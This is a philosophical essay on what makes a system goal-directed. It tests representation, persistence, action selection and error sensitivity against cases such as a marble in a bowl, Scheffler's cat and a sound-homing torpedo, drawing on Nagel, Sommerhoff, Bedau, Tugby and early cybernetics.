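# What makes a system goal-directed: representation, persistence, action selection and error sensitivity as necessary and sufficient conditions

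## The question, the four features and how cases test them

Goal-directedness is the property of being aimed at some outcome. Most people would say that a rat heading through a maze for food is goal-directed and that a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl is not. Yet both end up in a predictable place, can get there from many starting points, and head back if somebody nudges them off course. The question is what the rat has that the marble lacks.

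Biologists, philosophers, psychologists and engineers have all studied what makes a system goal-directed, the philosophers most intensively between the 1940s and the 1970s. The question is interesting partly because it raises a puzzle about causes. A rat runs to get a meal it has not yet eaten, but a future meal cannot cause a present run. Philosophers call this the problem of backwards causation, as Garson explains in *Function and Teleology*. Anyone who explains behaviour by its goal therefore has to identify a cause that exists while the behaviour is happening.

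### Nagel's three accounts

In lectures in 1977, the American philosopher Ernest Nagel sorted existing accounts of goal-directedness into three families. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha 2022) describes and criticises them. Two of them are the intentional account and the program account. The intentional account takes as its model an agent acting on purpose, whose mental representation of the wanted outcome causes the behaviour. On the program account, which Nagel took from the biologist Ernst Mayr, a process is goal-directed when an evolved set of internal instructions steers it toward an endpoint.

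On the system-property account, a system is goal-directed because its parts work together in a way that lets it reach its goal by various routes and compensate for disturbances. Nagel's example was human blood, which stays at about 90 percent water because the kidneys draw water out faster when there is too much and the muscles release more when there is too little. He preferred this account because it covers organisms without beliefs, parts of organisms, and machines.

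Nagel objected to the program account partly because nobody inspects a program before judging that a process has a goal. Okasha replies that this confuses what makes something goal-directed with how people can tell that it is. The reply seems right, and it applies beyond programs. People recognise gold by its colour, though its atomic number is what makes it gold. Likewise, a feature could be an excellent sign that a system has a goal without being part of what makes the system goal-directed.

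### The four features

**Representation.** A representation is an inner state that stands for something, can be wrong about it, and guides behaviour because of what it stands for. For example, a rat's inner state may still place food in the left arm of a maze after an experimenter has moved the food to the right. A representation need not be conscious. Okasha points out that cognitive scientists routinely attribute representations to an organism's subsystems, and the organism need not be aware of them. The candidate feature is specifically representation of the *goal state*, meaning the condition the system is supposedly aiming at, whether or not it ever gets there. A rat might have a perfect map of the maze but no inner state that stands for eating at the end of it.

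**Persistence** is the tendency to return to a course toward the goal state after a disturbance. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, give the example of a student who stops on the way to class to greet a friend and then walks on to the lecture hall. They measure persistence by how much more likely than chance the student is to move toward the hall, rather than away from it, after a disturbance. A related notion, plasticity, is the ability to reach the goal state from different starting points or by different routes. The student is plastic if she finds the hall from the dining room as well as from her dormitory. They measure plasticity by how much her path lengthens as she starts further away, compared with that of someone who always walks straight there. Their results suggest that persistence and plasticity vary partly independently.

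Persistence differs from goal retention, which is keeping the same goal over time. Suppose the student walks to class through every interruption all week and then drops the course on Friday. She was persistent, and she did not retain her goal. Lee and McShea's measure would not register the change, because it assumes that the goal and the walker's propensities stay fixed. Other writers run the two together. *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* (2026), a paper on artificial agents, defines persistence as preserving "goal-coherence under disturbance", which sounds more like retention. Okasha observes that people often pursue something fleetingly and then turn to something else, and he counts this as a lack of persistence. Some of his cases look more like a lack of retention, and they leave open whether the person would have returned to course while she still had the goal.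 (Mathematicians who study random walks use the word in yet another way, for continuing in the same direction, so that a bacterium swimming steadily away from its food would count as persistent.)

A system selects actions for a goal when it produces one of several available behaviours because that behaviour leads toward the goal state. A rat at a fork may turn left out of habit, because the left arm is darker, or because the food is on the left. Only the third explanation meets this definition, and an observer who sees only the turn cannot tell which is correct. *GOALIATH* (Hommel, 2021) proposes one mechanism for action selection in humans. People store links between movements and their past effects. A goal supplies criteria, the stored links compete to match them, and the best match determines the action. Several criteria usually operate at once, so the selected action is often a compromise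 among them.

**Error sensitivity.** A system has this feature when it changes its behaviour in response to the gap between its present state and the goal state. The idea entered the debate through *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), a founding paper of cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. The paper describes behaviour "controlled by the margin of error at which the object stands" relative to a goal. It attributes this control to negative feedback, a loop in which a measured error produces a change that reduces the error.

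Correction during an act differs from learning between acts. Rosenblueth and colleagues noted in 1943 that a snake strikes at a frog so fast that nerve signals from its eyes probably could not reach its muscles in time to alter the movement, so the strike contains no correction. A snake that missed and aimed better on its next attempt would still be responding to error, but only between strikes. Their paper is unclear on this distinction. They class such strikes as purposeful behaviour without feedback, but they also suggest that all purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback, because some signal from the goal must guide the behaviour "at some time". The claim that goals require error sensitivity can be plausible or implausible depending on when the system must respond to error.

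Other accounts of goal-directedness rely on features outside these four. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau argues that mechanical descriptions like the four-feature one fail because they leave out value, the respect in which an outcome is good. *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization* (2026) starts from self-maintenance and treats anything that can keep itself in existence as at least a candidate for having goals.

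### Necessary and sufficient conditions

A necessary condition for goal-directedness is a feature that every goal-directed system must have. A sufficient condition is a feature, or a set of features, that guarantees a system is goal-directed. Similarly, oxygen is necessary for an ordinary fire but not sufficient, since a room can be full of air without being on fire. Oxygen, fuel and enough heat are jointly sufficient, meaning that together they guarantee a fire, though none does alone.

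A feature is not necessary if some system has a goal without it, and not sufficient if some system has the feature but no goal. Two conditions outside the four illustrate these tests. The first is that a system must be able to reach its goal. Okasha mentions a salmon whose native stream has dried up. The fish still seems to be heading for the stream, so being able to reach the goal appears unnecessary. The second is that control by an internal program is enough for a system to have a goal. Suppes (2012) recounts Nagel's reply in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*. Nagel held that a program controls the knee-jerk reflex, but that the leg does not persist toward anything.

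A single counterexample can refute the claim that a feature is necessary or that the four together are sufficient, but no number of confirming cases can prove either claim, because the next case may be an exception. The two kinds of claim are also independent. All four features might be necessary but not sufficient, if a fifth were also required. Or the four together might be sufficient even though a system could have a goal without one or two of them.

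A defender of a condition can answer a counterexample by disputing either whether the system has the feature or whether it has a goal. The first reply is easiest when the feature comes in degrees, so a case with a faint trace of a feature is a poor test of whether the feature is necessary. Lee and McShea think that goal-directedness itself comes in degrees, and they decline to name any value of persistence or plasticity above which a system counts as goal-directed.

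Decades of this procedure have not produced an agreed definition, and Lee and McShea recommend measuring goal-directedness instead of searching for one. That may be good advice for biologists, but the individual tests are still useful, because we learn something by finding that goals do not require some feature, even if a full definition never follows.

### What a judgement about a case can prove

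Bedau writes that "we can readily identify goal-directed systems" and contrasts a woodpecker hunting for grubs with a pendulum coming to rest. Okasha notes that Mayr and Nagel also assumed they already knew which things have goals, and used this supposed knowledge as the data for their theories.

There are reasons to trust judgements about which systems are goal-directed less. In a classic experiment that Hommel describes, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of geometric shapes moving across a surface, and the viewers told stories about what the shapes wanted. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg imagined simple vehicles, made of a few parts wired to respond to things like light, whose movements would look goal-directed to an observer. Judgements have also changed over time. Suppes quotes a 1961 passage in which Nagel recalls that, before Newton, natural philosophers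 regarded falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed because they thought each was travelling to its natural place.

Okasha also worries that "goal-directed" may not pick out a natural kind, meaning a grouping, such as the chemical elements, that exists in nature whether or not anyone recognises it. The class includes embryos, thermoregulation, foraging, writing an article and the running of an engine, and explaining how one of these works does not explain how the others do. Perhaps all they share is that they provoke the same reaction in human observers.

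Judgements about cases are decent evidence about the concept of goal-directedness. Some philosophers wanted only an account of the concept. Millikan reports that Andrew Woodfield set out to find the necessary and sufficient conditions for applying sentences that contain "in order to" and similar phrases. If nearly everyone who understands the term "goal-directed" refuses to apply it to pendulums, then a definition that covers pendulums defines a different concept, or at least its defenders must explain why everyone is wrong. But judgements about cases cannot reveal a mechanism. Okasha gives the example of *Portia* spiders, which take detours around obstacles to reach their prey and appear to plan the route. Experiments found that they follow a simple rule about horizontal lines in their field of view, which refutes the judgement that they plan. Whether they still have the goal of reaching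 their prey depends on whether having a goal requires a plan, and intuition about the spider alone cannot settle that.

### Goals and functions

On the standard evolutionary theory, a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it. A function is easy to mistake for a goal, but some things have a function and no goal. Okasha remarks that one can ask what a stag's antlers are for, but it makes no sense to ask what their goal is. With behaviour, function and goal usually coincide. A bird's dance has the function of attracting mates, and attracting mates also seems to be the bird's goal in dancing.

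The philosopher Larry Wright found a case where a behaviour's goal and its function differ. Freshwater plankton move up and down over the course of a day. Wright argued in 1973 that the goal of this behaviour is to keep the light around them roughly constant, which an experimenter can check with artificial lamps. He thought its function is to keep their oxygen supply constant, because oxygen normally varies with sunlight. Okasha corrects the biology. Light is the main cue, but following it probably benefits plankton by helping them avoid predators. The goal and the function still differ, since plankton can track a laboratory lamp in a tank with no predators.

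Wright also thought that a function could be a later consequence of a goal, but Okasha disagrees. If a behaviour brings about the goal state, and the goal state brings about some benefit, then reaching the goal state has also helped the animal and has an equal claim to be the function. Goal and function clearly differ only when the benefit accompanies the goal state without being caused by it, as safety accompanies dim light. Such cases still show that knowing why evolution kept a behaviour is not enough to establish what the behaviour aims at, or whether it aims at anything.

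### Two meanings of "goal-directed"

Biologists often call any process goal-directed if it reliably reaches an endpoint and corrects itself on the way. Mayr included migration, courtship and the growth of an embryo. The marine biologist E. S. Russell had taken a similarly broad view in a 1945 book, a chapter of which the Nature Institute reprinted as *Goal-Directed Activity in Life* (2018). The usage continues in *Aspects of plant intelligence (ii)* (2026), which describes the regrowth of a whole flowering plant from a single cell or a cutting as goal-directed.

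Psychologists who study animal learning use "goal-directed" much more narrowly. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (2013) roughly defines goal-directed actions as those that animals choose because they think the actions lead to outcomes they want at the time. Dickinson and Pérez, in *Actions and Habits*, require both a desire for the outcome and a belief that the action causes it. They contrast such action with habit, as when a rat keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants. *Hierarchical Action Control* (2019) defines an action as goal-directed if it passes two tests: it changes when its causal link to its consequences changes, and it changes when the value of those consequences changes.

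An insect that flies toward a light is goal-directed in Mayr's sense, but Okasha points out that students of animal cognition treat it as a standard example of behaviour that is not. A biologist and a psychologist could agree on every fact about the insect and still dispute whether it is goal-directed. One way to find out whether they really disagree is to have them restate their claims without the word "goal-directed". If the biologist says that the insect corrects its course, and the psychologist says that no representation of the outcome causes its flight, both may be right. But if the biologist also claims that correcting a course involves representing where it leads, they do disagree about the insect.

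## A marble in a bowl: reaching an end state without a goal

A marble pushed up the side of a round bowl rolls back, overshoots and finally settles at the bottom, wherever on the side it starts. It therefore has both persistence and plasticity, yet almost nobody thinks it has a goal.

This is the standard objection to a family of definitions from the middle of the twentieth century. The Cambridge philosopher R. B. Braithwaite, in *Scientific Explanation* (1953), treated plasticity as the mark of goal-directed behaviour. He took all the sets of conditions under which a behaviour would lead to some outcome and called this collection the behaviour's variancy. The larger the variancy, the more plastic the behaviour. Tugby's *Teleology* (2024) points out that these conditions can be different environments altogether, and not just different starting places. The marble's variancy is large on either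 reading. It includes pushes in every direction, at every strength short of one that sends the marble over the rim. Defenders of such definitions conceded, in words that Bedau quotes, that persistence and plasticity occur in "well nigh all processes in which some equilibrium state is restored". (An equilibrium state is one that a system settles into and then stays in.)

Requiring a system to get round obstacles would exclude the marble, but not everything that lacks a goal. The marble arguably has only a weak kind of plasticity, since a pencil laid across the bowl stops it, whereas a rat would go round. But water running down a hillside flows round a rock, and Bedau lists water flowing downhill among the things that have no goal.

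### Sommerhoff's directive correlation

Gerd Sommerhoff tried to state exactly what it is for a response to suit its circumstances. His definition, in *Analytical Biology* (1950), relates four things. G is an outcome at some later time. E is the state of the circumstances shortly before that, and R is the response at the same moment as E. C is a still earlier condition that influences both E and R. The response R is "directively correlated" to E with respect to G if three things hold:

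1. C could have had other values within some range, and any of them would have changed both E and R.
2. These changes would have come in matched pairs, with one value of R for each value of E.
3. Every matched pair leads to G, and no mismatched pair does.

Suppose a hen pecks at a grain. C is the grain's position when the hen looks, E is its position when the beak comes down, R is the direction of the peck, and G is the beak meeting the grain. If the grain had been further left, the hen would have pecked further left. A peck to the left hits a grain on the left but misses one on the right.

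Unfortunately, the marble fits the same pattern. Let C be a push, E the side of the bowl the push moves the marble to, R the direction of the force on the marble there, and G rest at the bottom. A push to the left puts the marble on the left and produces a force to the right, and a push to the right does the reverse. In both cases the force brings the marble back. If the marble were on the left and the force also pointed left, the force would drive it up the side and out of the bowl.

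### Nagel's orthogonality requirement

A hen can peck in the wrong direction, but the bowl cannot push a marble on its left side further left. Sommerhoff saw this difference, and Nagel adopted his requirement that the variables be *orthogonal*, meaning that, within certain limits, any value of one at a given moment is compatible with any value of the other at that moment. Montévil (2017), in *Philosophical accounts of biological functions*, classes Sommerhoff and Braithwaite as behaviourists and Nagel as a mechanist, but Nagel followed Sommerhoff on this point.

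*Teleology* sets out Nagel's account in full. When a system is in its goal state G, a primary variation is a change in one of its variables that would take it out of G if everything else stayed the same. The system is directed toward G if its other parts then change so as to keep it in G or bring it back. The orthogonality condition requires that the disturbed and compensating variables be able to vary independently.

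For the marble, the disturbed variable is its position, which we can measure as the angle θ between the marble and the lowest point, as seen from the centre of the bowl's curve. The compensating variable is the force that pulls it back along the surface. If the marble has mass m and gravity has strength g, that force is

F = mg sin θ.

Since m and g do not change, the angle determines the force. At 10 degrees, the force is always about 17 percent of the marble's weight. The two variables are not independent, so the marble fails the test.

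In Nagel's blood example, suppose a long drink raises the water content from its usual 90 percent to 91. The compensating variables are the rates at which the kidneys and the muscles work. Physics and chemistry would allow blood at 91 percent to flow through kidneys that remove water quickly, slowly or, as can happen in kidney failure, not at all. The variables are therefore independent, as Nagel's condition requires.

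Orthogonality seems to separate the two cases only because we unfairly allowed the kidneys to fail while holding the bowl fixed. In a healthy body at a given moment, the water content of the blood controls what the kidneys do, since otherwise they could not compensate for anything. So if we hold the organisation of each system fixed, the blood fails the test as well.

Nagel answered by disregarding any dependence that the system itself creates and counting only dependence that follows from the laws of nature. He illustrated this with the Watt governor, a device with two spinning arms that controls an engine's steam supply. The spread of the arms depends on the engine's speed while the governor is attached, but any speed is compatible with any spread once it is disconnected. Bedau replies that the same is true of the marble. If the bowl is shattered or its sides are sliced off, nothing pushes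 the marble back to the centre. The shape of the bowl, not the laws of nature alone, connects the marble's distance from the centre with a force toward it. So if we allow the organisation of the two systems to vary, both the governor and the marble pass Nagel's test.

I think Bedau's reply succeeds against orthogonality as Nagel stated it, though Nagel may have been trying to capture something real. The kidneys respond to water content through a mechanism that registers it, whereas nothing in the bowl registers the marble's position. But to require such a mechanism is to require error sensitivity, not independence between variables. *Teleology* treats the two requirements as complementary and suggests that negative feedback is one way a system can satisfy Nagel's.

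Nagel's version also has the odd consequence that a system could lose its goal when someone discovers a new law, even if nothing in the system changes. This is because, as Suppes explains, Nagel meant independence relative to the *known* laws of nature. Nagel accepted this relativity as an honest admission about the state of science.

Bedau also tests other readings of the requirement. One is that a goal-directed system needs at least two independent variables of any kind. A pendulum hanging from a rubber band meets this condition, since gravity acts on the bob while the room's temperature changes the length of the band. Another is that the system needs two independent *restoring* forces, like the kidneys and muscles that restore the blood's water content. A pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet beneath it meets this condition, because gravity and magnetism both pull the bob back to the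 centre. Requiring the two forces to be coordinated with each other would exclude the magnetic pendulum, but it would also exclude the blood, because the kidneys and muscles each respond to the water content and not to each other.

Marbles and ordinary pendulums are simple, but a system whose motion has complicated and indirect causes can also lack a goal. Bedau imagines such a system, a pendulum with a balloon, a rubber band, an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall, and a heater whose setting depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge.

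### Mayr's processes driven by physical law

Mayr excluded the marble more directly. He called a process *teleomatic* if it reaches its end state automatically, through physical law alone, as a falling stone reaches the ground. The word "alone" is a problem, because everything the kidneys do also follows physical laws. According to Okasha, Nagel objected that applying the idea consistently would exclude the working of a clock, which Mayr wanted to include.

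Mayr could answer that an evolved program guides the kidneys and that no program guides the marble. But then only the program distinguishes them, and "teleomatic" is just a name for whatever lacks one. The exclusion is then only as good as the account of programs it relies on, and the real test of that account is growing embryos.

### What the system would do if disturbed

So far persistence and plasticity have been patterns in what a system does, but a system may never get the chance to show them. Kidneys that never have to deal with too much water still seem directed at keeping the right amount. Animals also fail to reach their goals. The philosopher Israel Scheffler described a cat crouching in front of a mousehole from which no mouse emerges. Its behaviour fits the goals of catching a mouse and catching a bird equally well, and the cat never catches anything that would show which goal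 it had.

The natural remedy is to define goals by what a system *would* do. On this counterfactual account, a system is directed toward G if it would still reach G despite any of a range of disturbances. Nagel himself spoke this way about blood, saying that the kidneys would have adjusted their activity if the blood had contained more water.

This change does not exclude the marble. A marble lying still at the bottom of a bowl would return there if someone pushed it, so under the counterfactual account it has a goal even if nobody has touched it.

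Tugby (2024) argues in *The property of goal-directedness* that the account has a further problem, familiar from the study of dispositions. A disposition is a property such as fragility, which a glass has even if it never breaks. One might define a thing as fragile if and only if it would break if struck. C. B. Martin refuted definitions of this form with the example of a live wire attached to a machine that cuts the power the instant anything conductive touches the wire. The wire is live, but no current would flow if a conductor touched it.

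Tugby constructs a parallel case from Scheffler's cat. Suppose the cat is crouching at a mousehole in order to catch a mouse, and no mouse comes. According to the counterfactual account, its crouching has that goal if and only if the cat would have caught a mouse had one appeared, chasing it if necessary. But suppose the cat's owner was ready to offer it salmon, which it much prefers, the moment a mouse came out. The cat would then have turned to the salmon and let the mouse go. The counterfactual is therefore false, and the account implies that the cat was not trying to catch a mouse. Yet the cat was waiting for a mouse all along, and the owner's unfulfilled plan made no difference to it.

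The cat in this story lacks goal retention, since the salmon would have replaced its goal. A defender might add that the cat would have caught the mouse *if it had kept its goal*. That is true, but it uses the notion of a goal to define a goal. The philosopher David Lewis suggested a better repair for dispositions, stipulating that the thing keeps the internal properties responsible for the disposition. The corresponding repair here would require the cat to keep the relevant features of its mind and body until the hunt is over. That deals with the salmon but not with interference from outside. Tugby imagines a bird of prey that strikes to kill but keeps missing because its prey cast disorienting shadows. The bird does not reach its goal even though nothing inside it changes.

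Woodfield considered adding the condition that there must be no obstacles. But a complete list of obstacles would never end. If an obstacle is instead defined as anything that prevents the outcome, the condition becomes empty, because even a marble would reach the moon if nothing prevented it.

The salmon shows that a system can have a goal even when the counterfactual is false. Scheffler worried about the reverse, that the counterfactual can be true of something that isn't the goal. If a bowl of cream had appeared, the cat would have gone for it, so the account seems to make cream a goal of its crouching. A defender could answer that crouching at a hole helps the cat catch mice but not get cream. That is a fair answer about cream, but it would not distinguish a cat waiting for a mouse from one waiting for a vole.

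Tugby does not claim to have proved that every counterfactual definition must fail. Even if they all do, systems could still have goals, just as glass is fragile even if nobody can define fragility by what would happen to it. The cat's goal may explain what the cat would do in most circumstances without being identical to any list of such facts. Tugby explores the idea that goal-directedness is itself a real disposition of certain systems. The marble remains a problem for this proposal because it too is disposed to return to the bottom of the bowl. *Teleology* attributes goals only to complex systems organised in the right way, but Bedau's elaborate pendulum shows how hard it is to specify that organisation.

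### Accepting that marbles have goals

Someone could avoid all these difficulties by accepting that the marble has a goal. *Teleology* takes this option seriously. Braithwaite and Nagel thought that persistence and plasticity come in degrees, so perhaps the marble is goal-directed, but much less so than a homing missile. Rosenblueth and Wiener seem to have accepted such cases, since in 1950 they gave a magnetic compass and a weighted roulette wheel as examples.

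Nagel objected that if nearly every process were goal-directed, the concept would distinguish nothing and we would not need it. A good answer is that goal-directedness comes in degrees, so the concept can still distinguish between processes, just as temperature is a useful measure even though everything has one.

It is harder to say what the degrees measure. If they measure the range of disturbances from which a system recovers, then a marble in a deep bowl is more goal-directed than the same marble in a saucer, yet nobody believes that a deeper bowl makes a marble more like a rat. It may help to count *kinds* of disturbance instead, since the marble recovers from pushes but not from a drop of glue. Numerical measures like Lee and McShea's can make such comparisons precise, but they cannot show that they measure what people had in mind when they distinguished rats from marbles.

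Bedau's second objection is that a malfunctioning system would count as directed at the wrong goal. Suppose that disease causes a body to hold its blood at 93 percent water and to return to that level after every disturbance. A doctor would say that the body is failing to keep its water content where it should be. But if having a goal requires only persistence and plasticity, then 93 percent is the goal and the body is achieving it. By the same standard, the marble can never miss its goal, even if it settles in a dent halfway up the side of the bowl. Accepting that the marble has a goal on these terms means giving up much of the difference between a system's goal and the state in which it happens to settle, and that difference was one of the main reasons for talking about goals.

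Bedau argues that whether a system has a goal doesn't depend on whether anyone cares where it ends up. There are probably undiscovered organisms whose goals interest nobody, and caring about a marble would not give it a goal.

Bedau's own proposal is that the marble isn't goal-directed because its return to the bottom benefits nothing. He imagines a creature with a marble and bowl inside it as an organ of balance. The marble moves exactly as before, but its motion now benefits the creature, and Bedau thinks this makes the marble part of a goal-directed system. It does, but the creature presumably already had the goal of keeping its balance, and the marble has acquired a *function* in serving that goal. A function is not a goal, as the stag's antlers show, so the example is weaker evidence about goals than it first appears.

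In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama describe goals as temporary attractors, states toward which a system tends to move, but they connect these to an organism's maintenance of itself. The bottom of a bowl is an attractor too, but on their view the marble has no process of self-maintenance for its rolling to contribute to.

If the marble has no goal, then persistence and plasticity together are not sufficient for goal-directedness, and the original definition is wrong even if none of these proposals is right. Someone could consistently call the marble goal-directed, but they would be using the term in a wider sense and would need another term for whatever the rat has and the marble lacks.

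## A target-seeking torpedo: correction by error, and goals that send no signal

A torpedo that homes on sound can carry underwater microphones on its left and right sides. If a ship's engine sounds louder on the left, the rudder turns the torpedo left until the sound is equally loud on both sides. Something in the torpedo registers that it is off course, whereas nothing in the bowl registered the marble's position. Many people who would never say that a marble has a goal would say that the torpedo is after the ship.

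Rosenblueth and colleagues used a target-seeking torpedo as their example of a machine with a purpose of its own. Their 1943 paper grew out of war work. Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that Wiener and Bigelow had tried to build a predictor for anti-aircraft guns, which would forecast where an enemy plane would be when a shell reached it. The project failed, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful systems as ones that reduce the gap between a current state and an intended one.

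The torpedo also suggests a way round the problem of backwards causation. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought that explanations by goals had fallen into disrepute mainly because people took them to require causes that come after their effects. But the noise of the ship turns the torpedo's rudder, and that noise reaches the torpedo before the explosion. If a present error steers the torpedo, we can explain its behaviour by its goal without treating the future explosion as a cause.

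### How the 1943 paper classifies behaviour

Rosenblueth and colleagues count any change of a thing in relation to its surroundings as behaviour. They study it by comparing what goes into an object with what comes out, and they leave the object's internal organisation aside. They then make a series of divisions:

- Behaviour is *active* if the object supplies the energy for it, and otherwise *passive*, like the flight of a thrown stone.
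- Active behaviour is *purposeful* if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, and otherwise random. A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event.
- Purposeful behaviour is *teleological* if signals from the goal modify it along the way.
- Teleological behaviour is *predictive* if it anticipates where the target will be. An amoeba merely follows whatever attracts it, but a cat runs toward the place a mouse is heading for.

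The first division would exclude the marble, because gravity supplies the energy for its return. It would also exclude a soaring bird, which Rosenblueth and colleagues class as passive because it rides on energy from the air. A vulture circling in search of a carcass would then have no purpose. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, notes that Rosenblueth and Wiener allowed for passive purposeful behaviour in 1950. That change makes it possible to count the vulture as purposeful, but it also let in the compass and the weighted roulette wheel, which are much more like the marble.

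The 1943 paper rejects the idea that all machines have purposes. People design clocks for a purpose, but a clock does not move toward any specific final condition. A gun can serve a purpose, but its owner can equally well fire it at random. The torpedo differs from both because pursuing a target is part of how it works.

### A feedback loop in numbers

Suppose a machine is 8 metres to the right of the line it should be on. At each step it measures its error, *e*, and moves back by *k* times that amount. Its new error is

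e − ke = (1 − k)e.

If *k* is 0.5, each step removes half the error, so 8 becomes 4, then 2, then 1. If *k* is 2.5, the machine overcorrects. It moves 20 metres left and ends up 12 metres on the wrong side, at −12. It then moves 30 metres right, to 18.

| k | Successive errors | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8, 4, 2, 1 | The error shrinks toward zero |
| 1 | 8, 0, 0, 0 | One step removes the whole error |
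| 1.5 | 8, −4, 2, −1 | The machine swings from side to side, less each time |
| 2 | 8, −8, 8, −8 | The swings stay the same size |
| 2.5 | 8, −12, 18, −27 | The swings grow |

The error shrinks only if *k* is between 0 and 2. If *k* is negative, the machine moves away from the line at every step, which is the simplest kind of positive feedback.

When *k* is 0.5, the error never reaches exactly zero, but Bedau points out that accounts in the cybernetic tradition require only that a system get ever closer to its goal or oscillate around it. The machine in the last row oscillates around its line, but more and more widely, which defenders of these accounts can hardly have meant to include.

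Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a machine that steers toward a moving light, overshoots, receives an even stronger signal to turn back, overshoots by more and finally misses. Every turn begins in the right direction. They write that badly damped feedback becomes positive at certain frequencies of oscillation. A simple example gives a rough idea of why. If the machine is 8 metres too far to the right and moves 20 metres to the left, the first 8 metres correct the error and the other 12 create a new one.

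They saw the same pattern in patients with disease of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain. Such a patient shows no obvious disorder at rest, but when she lifts a glass of water to her mouth, her hand swings more and more widely until the water spills. According to Nahas, Wiener had asked Rosenblueth whether any illness made people overshoot in this way, and Rosenblueth immediately named purpose tremor. The 1943 paper suggests that the main function of the cerebellum is to control feedback in purposeful movement. The resemblance is a good reason to investigate that idea but only weak evidence for it, because several faults can make a feedback loop unstable, such as corrections that are too large or too late.

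The patient plainly has the goal of drinking, and her hand responds to error, yet it does not return to a course toward her mouth. Error sensitivity can therefore occur without persistence, and a system can have a goal without being persistent, at least within a single movement. (She may well be persistent over a longer period, if she puts the glass down and asks for a straw.)

The machine is a harder case because it cannot tell anyone what it was trying to do. Tugby asks what distinguishes a goal-directed system that never reaches its goal from a system with no goal. For the overshooting machine, the obvious answer is that something inside it measures the direction of the light and turns the machine towards it. But this is a fact about the machine's internal organisation, which the method of the 1943 paper leaves out.

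### A strike too fast to correct

Rosenblueth and colleagues seem to require negative feedback for all purposeful behaviour, yet they call some behaviour without it purposeful, such as the snake's strike discussed earlier and a frog's strike at a fly.

Nahas suggests that they use "feedback" in two senses. A signal from the goal *starts* every purposeful act, but further signals guide it only in teleological behaviour. This reading makes their position consistent, but it weakens the requirement so much that it no longer concerns error. Suppose the fly is 30 degrees to the left, and the frog aims its tongue 30 degrees to the left. The fly's position determined the aim, but if a weak muscle carries the tongue only 25 degrees, nothing in the strike corrects the error. Engineers call this feedforward, because the information sets the output in advance. In feedback, the effects of the output come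 back as input.

Another of the paper's examples does not fit Nahas's reading at all. Rosenblueth and colleagues imagine a machine that is insensitive to light but has been set to hit a luminous object. No signal from the object reaches this machine, even at the start. A signal may have reached the person who aimed it, but then the machine is in the same position as the gun, which they deny has a purpose of its own.

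Feedback *before* the act doesn't seem to save the requirement. A frog might use feedback to turn until the fly is straight ahead and only then strike, so that the strike completes a movement that has already involved correction. But sometimes a fly lands directly in front of a frog, and the frog strikes without turning. That strike seems to be aimed at the fly just as much as the first.

Learning between acts does not rescue the requirement that goal-directed behavior respond to error either. A frog that missed to the left and aimed further right next time would be responding to error across strikes, but its first strike comes before any such learning. Evidence also suggests that frogs never learn from some errors. In the 1940s the neurobiologist Roger Sperry rotated frogs' eyes by 180 degrees. The frogs struck downward at lures above them and did not learn to do better. If the inability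 to correct this error showed that their strikes had no goal, then the strikes of normal frogs would have no goal either, since their nervous systems presumably have the same limitation. We would have to conclude that no frog has ever tried to catch a fly, which seems implausible.

Natural selection corrected the aim of frogs over many generations, because frogs that missed left fewer offspring. Here the lineage responds to error, not the individual frog. Selection also explains what the strike is for, but that is its function and need not be its goal.

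A better defence is to consider a longer stretch of behaviour. A strike is one part of a hunt, and a hungry frog that misses may strike again. Perhaps the hunt must involve some response to error even if its parts need not. This is much more plausible than requiring correction during every act, but single attempts are still a problem for it. Someone might throw a coin at a bucket at the bottom of a well and walk away without waiting for the sound. The throw had a goal, but the thrower never responded to how it was going. A defender could say that she *would* have thrown differently if she had known that her aim was bad. That may be true, but the claim is now about what a system would do, and it faces the same kind of difficulty as in the case of the cat and the salmon dinner.

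### Taylor against the cyberneticians

The October 1950 issue of *Philosophy of Science* contained a criticism of the 1943 paper, a reply and a rejoinder. In the criticism, *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, the American philosopher Richard Taylor (1950) objected to most of the paper's definitions. If behaviour is any change in relation to surroundings, he argued, then a still object behaves whenever other things move around it, as a boulder does in a river. He also noted that the definition of a goal depends on the word "correlation", which appears only once and without explanation. He took it in its ordinary sense, that two things stand in some mutual relationship.

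On that reading almost any outcome could be a goal. A clock whose spring runs down at noon reaches a final condition in a definite relation to the position of the sun, although Rosenblueth and colleagues had said that a clock moves toward no final condition.

Taylor also doubted that anyone could pick out the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly bringing in human purposes. A torpedo hits a ship, but it also uses up its fuel, makes a loud noise and leaves wreckage on the seabed. Why is only one of these its goal? Saying that feedback controls the torpedo does not help if feedback means control by the distance from "a relatively specific goal", because then we have to know the goal before we can identify the error. Taylor offered another formulation, in which an object is under negative feedback when the effects of its behaviour act back on it to oppose what it is doing. This avoids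 the circularity, but it does not tell us what the goal is.

A cybernetician could answer that we can identify the torpedo's goal from its wiring. The circuits compare the loudness on the torpedo's two sides and do not measure its fuel, and an engineer could discover this without knowing what anyone wanted the torpedo for. This is a good answer, but the goal it identifies is the loudest noise in the area rather than the ship. Lee and McShea describe a torpedo that turns aside toward a passing pod of whales. Once the whales sound equally loud on both sides, the torpedo has no error by its own measure, even though it is heading away from the ship. We call it off course because we have already decided that its goal is the ship.

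*Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior* is Rosenblueth and Wiener's reply to Taylor, who, they complained, seemed to object to almost everything in their earlier paper. They asked readers to imagine a car following a man along a road "with the clear purpose of running him down", and asked whether an analysis of the car's behaviour would differ in any important way if mechanical sense organs and controls guided it instead of a human driver. *The Engineering of Purpose* opens with this passage. Rosenblueth and Wiener also thought that a machine's goal could differ from its designer's. Tugby cites their remark that a weapon could turn out to be organised to kill innocent people, contrary to what its designer intended.

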